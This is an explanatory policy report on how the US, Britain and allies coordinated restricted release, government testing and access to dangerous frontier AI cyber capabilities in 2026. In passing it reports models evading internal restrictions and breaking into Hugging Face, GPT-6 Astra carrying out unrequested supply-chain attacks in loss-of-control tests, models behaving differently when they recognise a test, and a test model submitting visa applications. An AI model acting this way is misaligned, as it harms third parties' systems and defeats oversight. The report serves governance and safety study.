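# How allied countries coordinate the release of dangerous AI capabilities when other countries are left out

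## What is decided when a dangerous AI capability is released, and who decides

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. They write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Some now have capabilities that their developers, or the developers' home governments, consider too dangerous for ordinary release. During 2026, a few American companies and the US government decided, model by model, who could use or test such systems. They consulted some allies, Britain most of all, and left most countries out.

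The first prominent case came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public. The company's main worry was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

### High-risk capabilities and dual use

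A high-risk capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if it were widely available. One example is carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, the capability behind most of the events of 2026. Another is helping people make biological weapons.

Software flaws show why such capabilities are hard to handle. A flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its developers never intended. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where it might break, and tests the guess with an input that should make the program fail. Defenders and attackers both do this work. A defender then writes a patch, while an attacker turns the input into an exploit, a working way to crash or enter the system. Technology that serves both protection and attack is called dual use, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes cybersecurity as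 "inherently dual use".

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had hit five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model to find a way into a system overnight and have a complete exploit the next morning. According to Digital Watch, Anthropic had not trained the model to do this; the skill came with general improvement in coding and reasoning. It is therefore hard for a developer to make a model good at programming without also giving it this dangerous capability.

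Withholding such a model entirely would leave the flaws it can find unfixed, and whoever next builds a comparable model could exploit them. Publishing it would give attackers the capability on the same day as defenders. Most of the 2026 arrangements fall between these two options and aim for a defender head start, a period in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not yet have an equivalent.

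### The steps of release

Developers usually release a model in steps, and each step gives more people access and makes the release harder to undo. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese institutions with some foreign contributors, recommends that developers keep options for "human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown" where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. How many of those options remain depends on the release step.

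Release begins with internal use, when only the developer's staff and its automated agents run the model. The developer can still shut the model down or delete it, but cannot undo what it has already done outside the company. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in July 2026, models under internal evaluation at OpenAI got around their restrictions and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Outsiders have begun to examine models at this stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let four independent evaluators work with its internal models, training data and monitoring systems.

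Pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines the model, comes next. The government bodies that do this work are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the American scheme as a voluntary government review of up to 30 days, and British testing also rests on voluntary agreements. A developer can end the testers' access but cannot take back what they have learned. AISI had published its findings on Mythos Preview within two weeks of the announcement.

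At the third step, the developer lets approved organisations use the model, which is now restricted. A restricted model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only approved users may use. Developers usually provide it through structured access, keeping the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, also known as weights) on servers that they or a cloud company run. Approved users send requests and receive answers without holding a copy, on conditions about who they are and what the work is for. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in this way under the name Project Glasswing. The developer can close an account or narrow its permissions within minutes, but the customer still knows about any flaws it has found and keeps any exploits it has written. The arrangement also depends on keeping everyone else out. By late April, Anthropic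 was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached a version of Mythos, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald.

General release with safeguards opens the model to any customer but uses filters to limit access to the dangerous skill. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, and since October its verification programme has offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access with less blocking. The same model can therefore be at two steps of release at once. The Brennan Center (2026), for example, describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. A developer can still tighten the filters for everyone or switch the service off, but it cannot recall answers the model has already given. Governments can also restrict access after release, as a US order did when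 it shut foreign users out of Fable 5 for a few weeks in June.

The last step is to publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it and pass it on, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall it afterwards. Users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, and they can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Licence terms give little protection, since the Chinese military allegedly used open-weight models from Meta that the licence barred it from using. Theft of the weights at any earlier step could have much the same result as publication, except that the developer might not know about it.

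### Who controls what

Five kinds of party take part in these decisions, and each controls something the others need. The World Internet Conference report argues that responsibility should follow each party's actual control over models, interfaces and permissions. In 2026 that control was very uneven.

The developer holds the model's weights, writes the safeguards, sets the price and, unless someone stops it, chooses the customers. In April, for example, Anthropic named 11 partner organisations, all American. A developer also depends on others, especially the cloud companies through which it sells access.

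The developer's home government, which for the leading closed models is the US government, makes the laws the developer works under. Its strongest tool is export control, which lets it require a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It also regulates access to hardware. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports a rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The main instrument for the models themselves is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order instructs several agencies to build a classified set of cyber tests and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered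 frontier model" and falls under the voluntary review (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

Sources disagree about how voluntary the review is. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 26 June it was restricting a new model at the administration's request. In July two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC that the White House was now dictating which companies got access to the newest models. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the CNBC article). The denial is consistent with the wording of the order, which creates no licensing duty, but less consistent with the events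 of June, when the same government blocked two Anthropic models and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot settle the question by reading it. In mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

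Allied governments control no model weights, but they have testing skill, knowledge of their own networks, and any goodwill they enjoy in Washington. In April, Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. Its position was not secure because the White House wanted to review new models before AISI tested them, Stan (2026) reported in September in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 12 October, the minister responsible had said that testing of the latest models was under way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Other governments are also building testing skill. Germany decided on 8 June to set up its own AI security institute, LawAI (2026) reports.

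The allied group, meaning the friendly countries that take part in an access decision or benefit from it, has no fixed membership. In April it consisted only of Britain. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that in November the American congresswoman argued for giving priority access to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

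User organisations decide how to use the access they get, and they own much of the code that needs repair. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports about 50 initial partners in early April and a further expansion by early June. A trusted partner is a country or organisation approved to use a restricted model, but who approves them varies by scheme. Anthropic chose its own partners in April. The US government has since set up a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use advanced models before the public can, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

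An excluded country has no access to a restricted model and no say in who gets it. Allies can be excluded as well as adversaries. In April, Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission had no access, and neither did China. Excluded countries still run their own networks and regulate their own markets, and China also has developers who can release strong models of their own.

### Why only a few countries take part

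Few governments have any release decisions to make, because a handful of companies in one country develop the leading closed models. An agreement between those companies and their home government covers most of the models in question, so a restriction can take effect without any other government signing it.

The need for secrecy is also a reason to keep the number of recipients small. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and a list of them would be useful to any attacker who obtained it. Each additional recipient is another place from which the list, or access to the model, could leak. Even one company can leak material by accident, as Anthropic did in late March when a wrong setting in its publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic said it kept access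 small for safety and security reasons, and that the organisations asking for access differed in their ability to evaluate such a model safely.

Speed is another consideration. In the weeks after the announcement, the European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on how the company would share the model, and by then AISI had finished its tests. Larger gatherings have struggled to agree even on general principles. Özcan and colleagues note that the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 ended in a declaration with 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

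These reasons explain why the group is small better than they explain which countries are in it. Part of the exclusion is deliberate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI should help democracies defend themselves and defeat autocratic adversaries, and on that view China's absence is intended. Germany seems to have been left out in April more because time was short and the necessary arrangements did not yet exist.

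### Two collective-action problems

A collective-action problem arises when the result for everyone depends on choices that each party makes separately. Two kinds matter for access decisions, and economists who study public goods have names for both.

Withholding a dangerous AI capability is a weakest-link problem, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the developer that restricts its model least. Suppose six developers each have a model that can break into hospital networks. If five restrict theirs and the sixth publishes its weights, attackers get the capability much as they would if all six had published, and extra care by the other five adds no protection.

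The developer that restricts release the least may also have a reason to keep doing so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the standard model, in which two actors can each hold back or race ahead in AI development. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Each actor scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. The paper rejects this model of AI development because racing adds risks of catastrophe that fall on the winner too. The same reasoning applies to release, where a developer that publishes while its rivals hold back may win their customers. If the danger is great enough to hurt the publisher as well, holding back can be the better choice for each developer, provided that each expects the others to do the same.

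The 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, dropped a commitment to withhold an unsafe model if another laboratory releases a comparable one first. Rivals have meanwhile been catching up. In April Anthropic estimated that others would release similar cyber capabilities more widely in about 18 months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A September Mozilla report, cited by Tom's Hardware, put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. That estimate covers general capability, and the gap in cyber skills could be wider or narrower, but it suggests that withholding alone gives a head start of months.

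Repair, by contrast, is a best-shot problem. Thousands of products may contain the same free software library. If one team with a strong model finds a flaw in it and the maintainers issue a patch, every user of the library can install that patch, including users in excluded countries. If *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the quality of each defender's repair, everyone gets max(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ), even defenders who never had the model. Many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run the software in which Mythos found flaws, so they stand to gain from repairs made by a programme that excludes them. Anthropic (2026) took this approach on 8 October, when it offered free regular scans to open-source projects.

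The best-shot picture fits finding flaws well, but it fits fixing them less well. Someone has to check each report and write a patch, and each organisation is then responsible for installing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's figures for early November put the number of flaws found at 37,966, and Garrity could identify 217 as publicly fixed. Some of the difference is backlog, since by October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Mistaken reports also account for some of it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities.

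Some software, such as a ministry's own systems, is not shared, so patches to other people's code don't protect it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* mentions two British government pilots that used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. To do similar work, a country needs its own access to the AI or a partner that will run the search on its behalf.

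Repairing shared software and withholding a dangerous capability require different sets of countries. A small allied group, or even one company, can repair the software for everyone. Withholding lasts only if every developer with a comparable model takes part, and some of those developers work in countries that the group leaves out.

### Events from April to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
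|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | Digital Watch |
| Mid-April | AISI publishes its evaluation of Mythos Preview | Miami Herald |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Congressional Research Service |
| By 5 June | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to more organisations | Davison |
| 8 June | Germany decides to set up an AI security institute | LawAI |
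| Second week of June | The US government bars foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 | Brennan Center |
| 17 June | G7 leaders meet AI executives in Evian, France | Center for American Progress |
| 26 June | OpenAI restricts a new model at the US government's request | AsiaOne |
| 30 June | Anthropic says that the US has lifted export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChinaTechNews |
| July | OpenAI models under internal evaluation break into Hugging Face | Tom's Hardware |
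| Mid-July | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | ChinaTechNews |
| 17 July | Moonshot AI presents Kimi K3 | ChinaTechNews |
| Early August | The US administration reportedly completes its review framework without publishing it | Center for American Progress |
| 25 September | News breaks that the White House wants to review models before AISI tests them | Stan |
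| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of cyber access for vetted users | Anthropic |
| 8 October | Anthropic offers free security scans to open-source projects | Anthropic |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister says that AISI is testing the latest models | The Indian Express |
| 9 November | VulnCheck publishes its count of fixed flaws | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 16 November | The US government restricts remote access to advanced chips | The Korea Times |
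| November | OpenAI names four outside evaluators for its internal models | ITPro |
| November | Lori Trahan calls for priority access for Five Eyes allies | HeadTopics |

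## Judging whether a model is too dangerous for ordinary release

Someone has to judge that ordinary release of a model would be too dangerous before anyone can decide who may use it under restrictions. The assessor chooses a harm to guard against, sets a threshold for the capability that could cause it, tests the model, and decides what should follow if the model crosses the threshold. In 2026 the developers and the US government each made this judgement differently, and much of the government's process is secret.

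### From a feared harm to a decision

Assessors need a separate test for each kind of harm. A model can be excellent at breaking into networks and mediocre at biology, so testing one skill is little help in judging the other. Misuse, where a person directs the model to do harm, also needs a different test from loss of control, where the model does something harmful that nobody requested.

Assessors can set an absolute threshold, which is a fixed task such as taking over a company's network without human help. As models improve, almost every new one will eventually meet it. A relative threshold, such as "state of the art", depends on how a model compares with others, so it rises whenever a better model appears. Older models then drop out of scrutiny even though they can do as much damage as before. Some assessors instead use a proxy, often the computing power used in training. Developers can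 calculate this before running any test, but it misses small models that are unusually good at a dangerous task.

Testers judge a model's danger using substitute tasks, since nobody can responsibly try a real attack. A model usually does better on these tasks when testers give it better tools and more attempts, so a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe.

Crossing the threshold can lead to stronger safeguards, restricted access, a delay or a government review. These consequences cost the developer money, so a developer that judges its own model has a reason to set the threshold high or to treat an ambiguous result as a pass.

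### The developers' thresholds and who checks them

OpenAI grades cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy. In the 2025 version, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could do damage from inside the company.

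OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber capability in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the top level. It began releasing Astra two days later but gave only a small group access to the full cyber capabilities.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the technical report that accompanies the models), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Neither threshold covers cyberattacks, so the decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April was a separate judgement.

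The two schemes are hard to compare because OpenAI's cyber levels grade how capable a model is at one skill, while Anthropic's thresholds depend on whether the weapon is new. If one company's model is rated "High" and another's "below CB-2", a government cannot tell from the ratings which is more dangerous.

Both companies write their own thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with the companies and cannot overrule their decisions. The US Commerce Department added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting of the results.

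Six companies agreed to further checks on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers they agreed to: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. The auditors are to assess whether the controls work, but developers still decide where the threshold should be.

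### What AISI's cyber tests measure

AISI's tests give outsiders some evidence that does not come from the developer. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed the attack in three of ten runs, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

When an attack has many steps, small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its completion rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes all of them with probability *p*³². A model with *p* = 0.90 finishes about 3% of its runs, one with *p* = 0.963 about 30%, and one with *p* = 0.984 about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a model can still go from almost never finishing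 to finishing often without any dramatic change in skill, so an assessor who waits for the first completed attack gets little warning.

Ten runs also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the earlier one, but these runs alone are not enough to confirm it. They do show that models from two companies could complete the attack.

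On 28 September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs in a test for loss of control. Such an attack reaches its victims through a supplier, for example by planting malicious code in a software package they install. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs. A filter that looks only for dangerous requests from users would offer little protection here, because the request can be harmless.

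OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the Astra test. The result therefore shows what the underlying model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets around the filters, or if an approved user receives a version with fewer safeguards. It does not measure the risk from the public version, whose filters might have stopped many of the runs. To measure that risk, a tester has to repeat the test with the safeguards on.

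AISI's simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so a completed run does not mean that the model could take over a well-guarded bank. The test can also understate the danger, since a determined attacker may build better tools than the tester did or pay for far more attempts. A model that recognises an artificial environment may also behave differently in a real one. The scores are more reliable for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often real attacks would succeed.

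### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The US government's procedure comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office, but the cyber skill of Mythos and its successors led his administration to change course. An early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order makes vetting voluntary and gives the government at most 30 days with each model.

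Under Section 3 of the text the White House issued, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles signals intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian systems) are in charge of building the classified cyber benchmark. The NSA director decides which models it covers after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. The benchmark does not include biological weapons or loss of control.

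A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get the model early. The government's access comes before release to those partners, so a hospital or bank selected as a partner may have to wait for the government to finish.

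Section 3 of the order does not specify what should happen if the review finds a model too dangerous to release, which is one of the four parts of the judgement. The section also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a supporting statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

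The Congressional Research Service lists several gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. The service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and threats would become a target for attackers.

### The framework completed in August

The order gave the agencies 60 days to work out the details. In early August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on 4 August and told them the administration would not publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar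 with those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| Question | Text of the order | Framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who does the reviewing? | The NSA director decides which models count; no single reviewer has charge of the rest | Officials from several parts of the administration |
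| At what stage? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials prefer versions close to public release |
| On what conditions? | Confidentiality, security and protection of intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use |
| What about open models? | The order makes no separate provision for them | The framework leaves them out |
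| Can foreign governments be trusted partners? | The order does not mention them | Unclear |

People who heard the briefings told Axios that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The first term makes the threshold depend on what other models can do. If a stronger model appears in January, December's model may no longer be state of the art, even though it can still break into the same networks. The second term is broad enough to cover dangers well beyond the cyber skills that agencies must measure under the order.

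Leaving out open models creates another gap. The best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a capability that triggers a review at one company could become public elsewhere without one. Reviewing open models before publication could make a difference. The government can do little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, which is a reason not to review them after release.

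Secrecy may also discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme. Semafor reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefings may not opt in, because they know too little about the review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for publication in September, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Smaller companies have to guess at rules that their larger rivals have read and can prepare for.

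There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a published list of exploits would help attackers and let developers train their models to the test, but the whole threshold need not be secret. Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they are likely to face review. The administration has not adopted this proposal. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it leaves open, and there is no public sign that the administration has released or amended it since.

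### Why critics call it licensing

A licence is permission that someone must have before acting and that the authority can refuse. Formally, a developer needs no permission from the US government to release a model. The critics' argument is about what happens to a developer that releases one without permission.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a series of steps together amounted to licensing, though it concedes that no single step did. The order came out on 2 June, and ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad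 launch. In the think tank's account, OpenAI complied without a legal order because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI's statements give some support to this reading. The company said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as the risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports, but it also called cooperation the best way to wider access. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq had earlier argued that the risk of national security scrutiny and the damage to a company's reputation could make participation close to mandatory in practice.

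Critics on the right object too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was already in such a conflict, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk and the company was suing to overturn the label.

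The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary. The wording of the order and the official's July statement that companies decide on timing and scope both support this. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the country's lead in AI. The September accord also fits this account. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move away from the June order and towards corporate "self-policing". The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why the framework had to stay private.

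The events of June and July are good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence of a standing permit system. OpenAI held back one model for less than two weeks, and it had its own reasons to cooperate. People at the leading laboratories had told Axios in May that they wanted to release defensive tools quickly and avoid harsher measures. A better test would be a case where a developer declined the review and released a comparable model without penalty.

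Some critics accept that a government may need to stop a release. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports a government power to block unacceptably risky models after a third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism, according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. The secret framework has neither an outside assessor nor a published standard.

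### Reporting incidents after release

A threshold is a forecast of what a model will do, and later incidents can show that it was wrong. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which will try to learn of such incidents sooner. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

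The warning is not yet legally required. The first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force's 120-day deadline falls around 12 February 2027.

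The task force also considers a wider range of harms than the June order does. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". If the advisers' report leads to changes in the review, the government could start testing for the unrequested behaviour that AISI found in Astra.

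### What allies can conclude from a restriction

When the United States restricts a model, an allied government needs to know why. If testers found a serious danger, the ally should warn its hospitals and banks and closely examine comparable models on its own market. If the reason was commercial or diplomatic, the ally should negotiate for access or find another supplier. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats the American system as a question of AI sovereignty because other countries' access now depends on decisions they do not make.

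If Washington keeps its threshold for restricting models secret, an ally cannot tell how reliably a restriction signals danger. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous and Washington restricts 90% of those. If it restricts only 10% of the harmless ones, 90% of restricted models are dangerous, and an ally can treat a restriction as a reliable warning. If it restricts 50% of the harmless ones for policy reasons, only 64% of restricted models are dangerous.

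The summer's restrictions show how hard it is to judge from abroad whether a model is dangerous. The government blocked Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted the controls by the end of the month, after a dispute over whether someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein described the basis for the block as a "standardless" letter resting on contested technical facts. GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to clearance in 12 days. In either case, a foreign observer could conclude that engineers had fixed a danger or that a negotiation had ended.

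The lack of a restriction is just as hard to interpret. A model may go unreviewed because it is safe, because its weights are open, because a stronger model has overtaken it, or because its developer declined to take part. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but makes no provision for sharing them with allied governments. An ally could still assess a model itself by running tests like AISI's, but it would need access to the model. AISI lost and then regained such access during 2026.

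## Letting allied governments test a model before release

An allied government that cannot tell why Washington restricted a model can test the model itself, if it can get access. Developers choose whether to give that access, and in 2026 the US government also began to influence their decisions. Britain had the most to lose, because AISI's work depends on early access. In September, AISI did not get early access to an important model, but in October the British government announced that it would be able to test the newest models after all.

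### What each form of access allows

A tester needs time, computing power and a version of the model suited to testing for the danger it is worried about. The depth of its access determines which faults it can find. A government also needs permission to use what it learns, since a warning is of little use if its cyber agency cannot pass it on to hospitals and banks.

With the ordinary interface, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, as a paying customer would. The safeguards stay on, so the tester can check how the public version behaves and how easily someone could get past its filters. But when the model refuses a request, the tester learns little about what it could do without those safeguards.

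Developers can also offer the interface with some or all safeguards switched off. CAISI has said that developers frequently provide such versions, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The model stays on the developer's servers, but the tester can now measure what it can do. Some developers also show the tester part of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word or the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. They may also let the tester fine-tune the model.

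This extra information matters more as models improve. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, summarises a May event at the institute. Participants argued that testing through an interface was no longer enough, partly because some models recognise a test and change their behaviour. If a model's unedited reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested, the tester knows to treat a harmless answer with suspicion.

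On-site testers use computers that the developer controls, either at the developer's offices or in a locked-down environment. They can study the model's internal states there without taking a copy away. But a government may not want to put secret attack methods or details of its own networks on a company's machines. The American agreements address this by allowing tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. An ally with secret tests of its own would need a similar arrangement.

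A tester that holds the weights can run the model privately, examine every part of it and alter it. This allows the most thorough testing, but it also creates a second copy that a spy could steal or a careless employee could leak. The developer then depends on the tester's security as much as on its own.

Government testers have sometimes had much more than access to a model's interface. In September 2025, Anthropic said they had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). They also tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Testers can still find weaknesses in safeguards after release, but by then customers are already using the model.

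### RUSI's framework for secure access

Each form of access gives an attacker something to steal or misuse, and developers often cite this risk when they keep testers out. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to identify which risks come with each form of access. Their RUSI report draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government regulators, so applying it to AISI goes somewhat beyond its scope. A state agency may have better security than a small company, but it also belongs to a foreign government with its own interests.

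Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs and basic documents. Grey-box access adds fuller documentation, fine-tuning and some of the model's internals. White-box access covers everything, including weights and training data.

They then define seven security risks:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the answers (distillation).
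- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger, which affects every later user.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material leaks through error. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.
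- **Credential compromise:** someone steals a tester's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the test has ended, and someone exploits it.

Weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, can result from the other risks. The Access-Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps considerably, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect.

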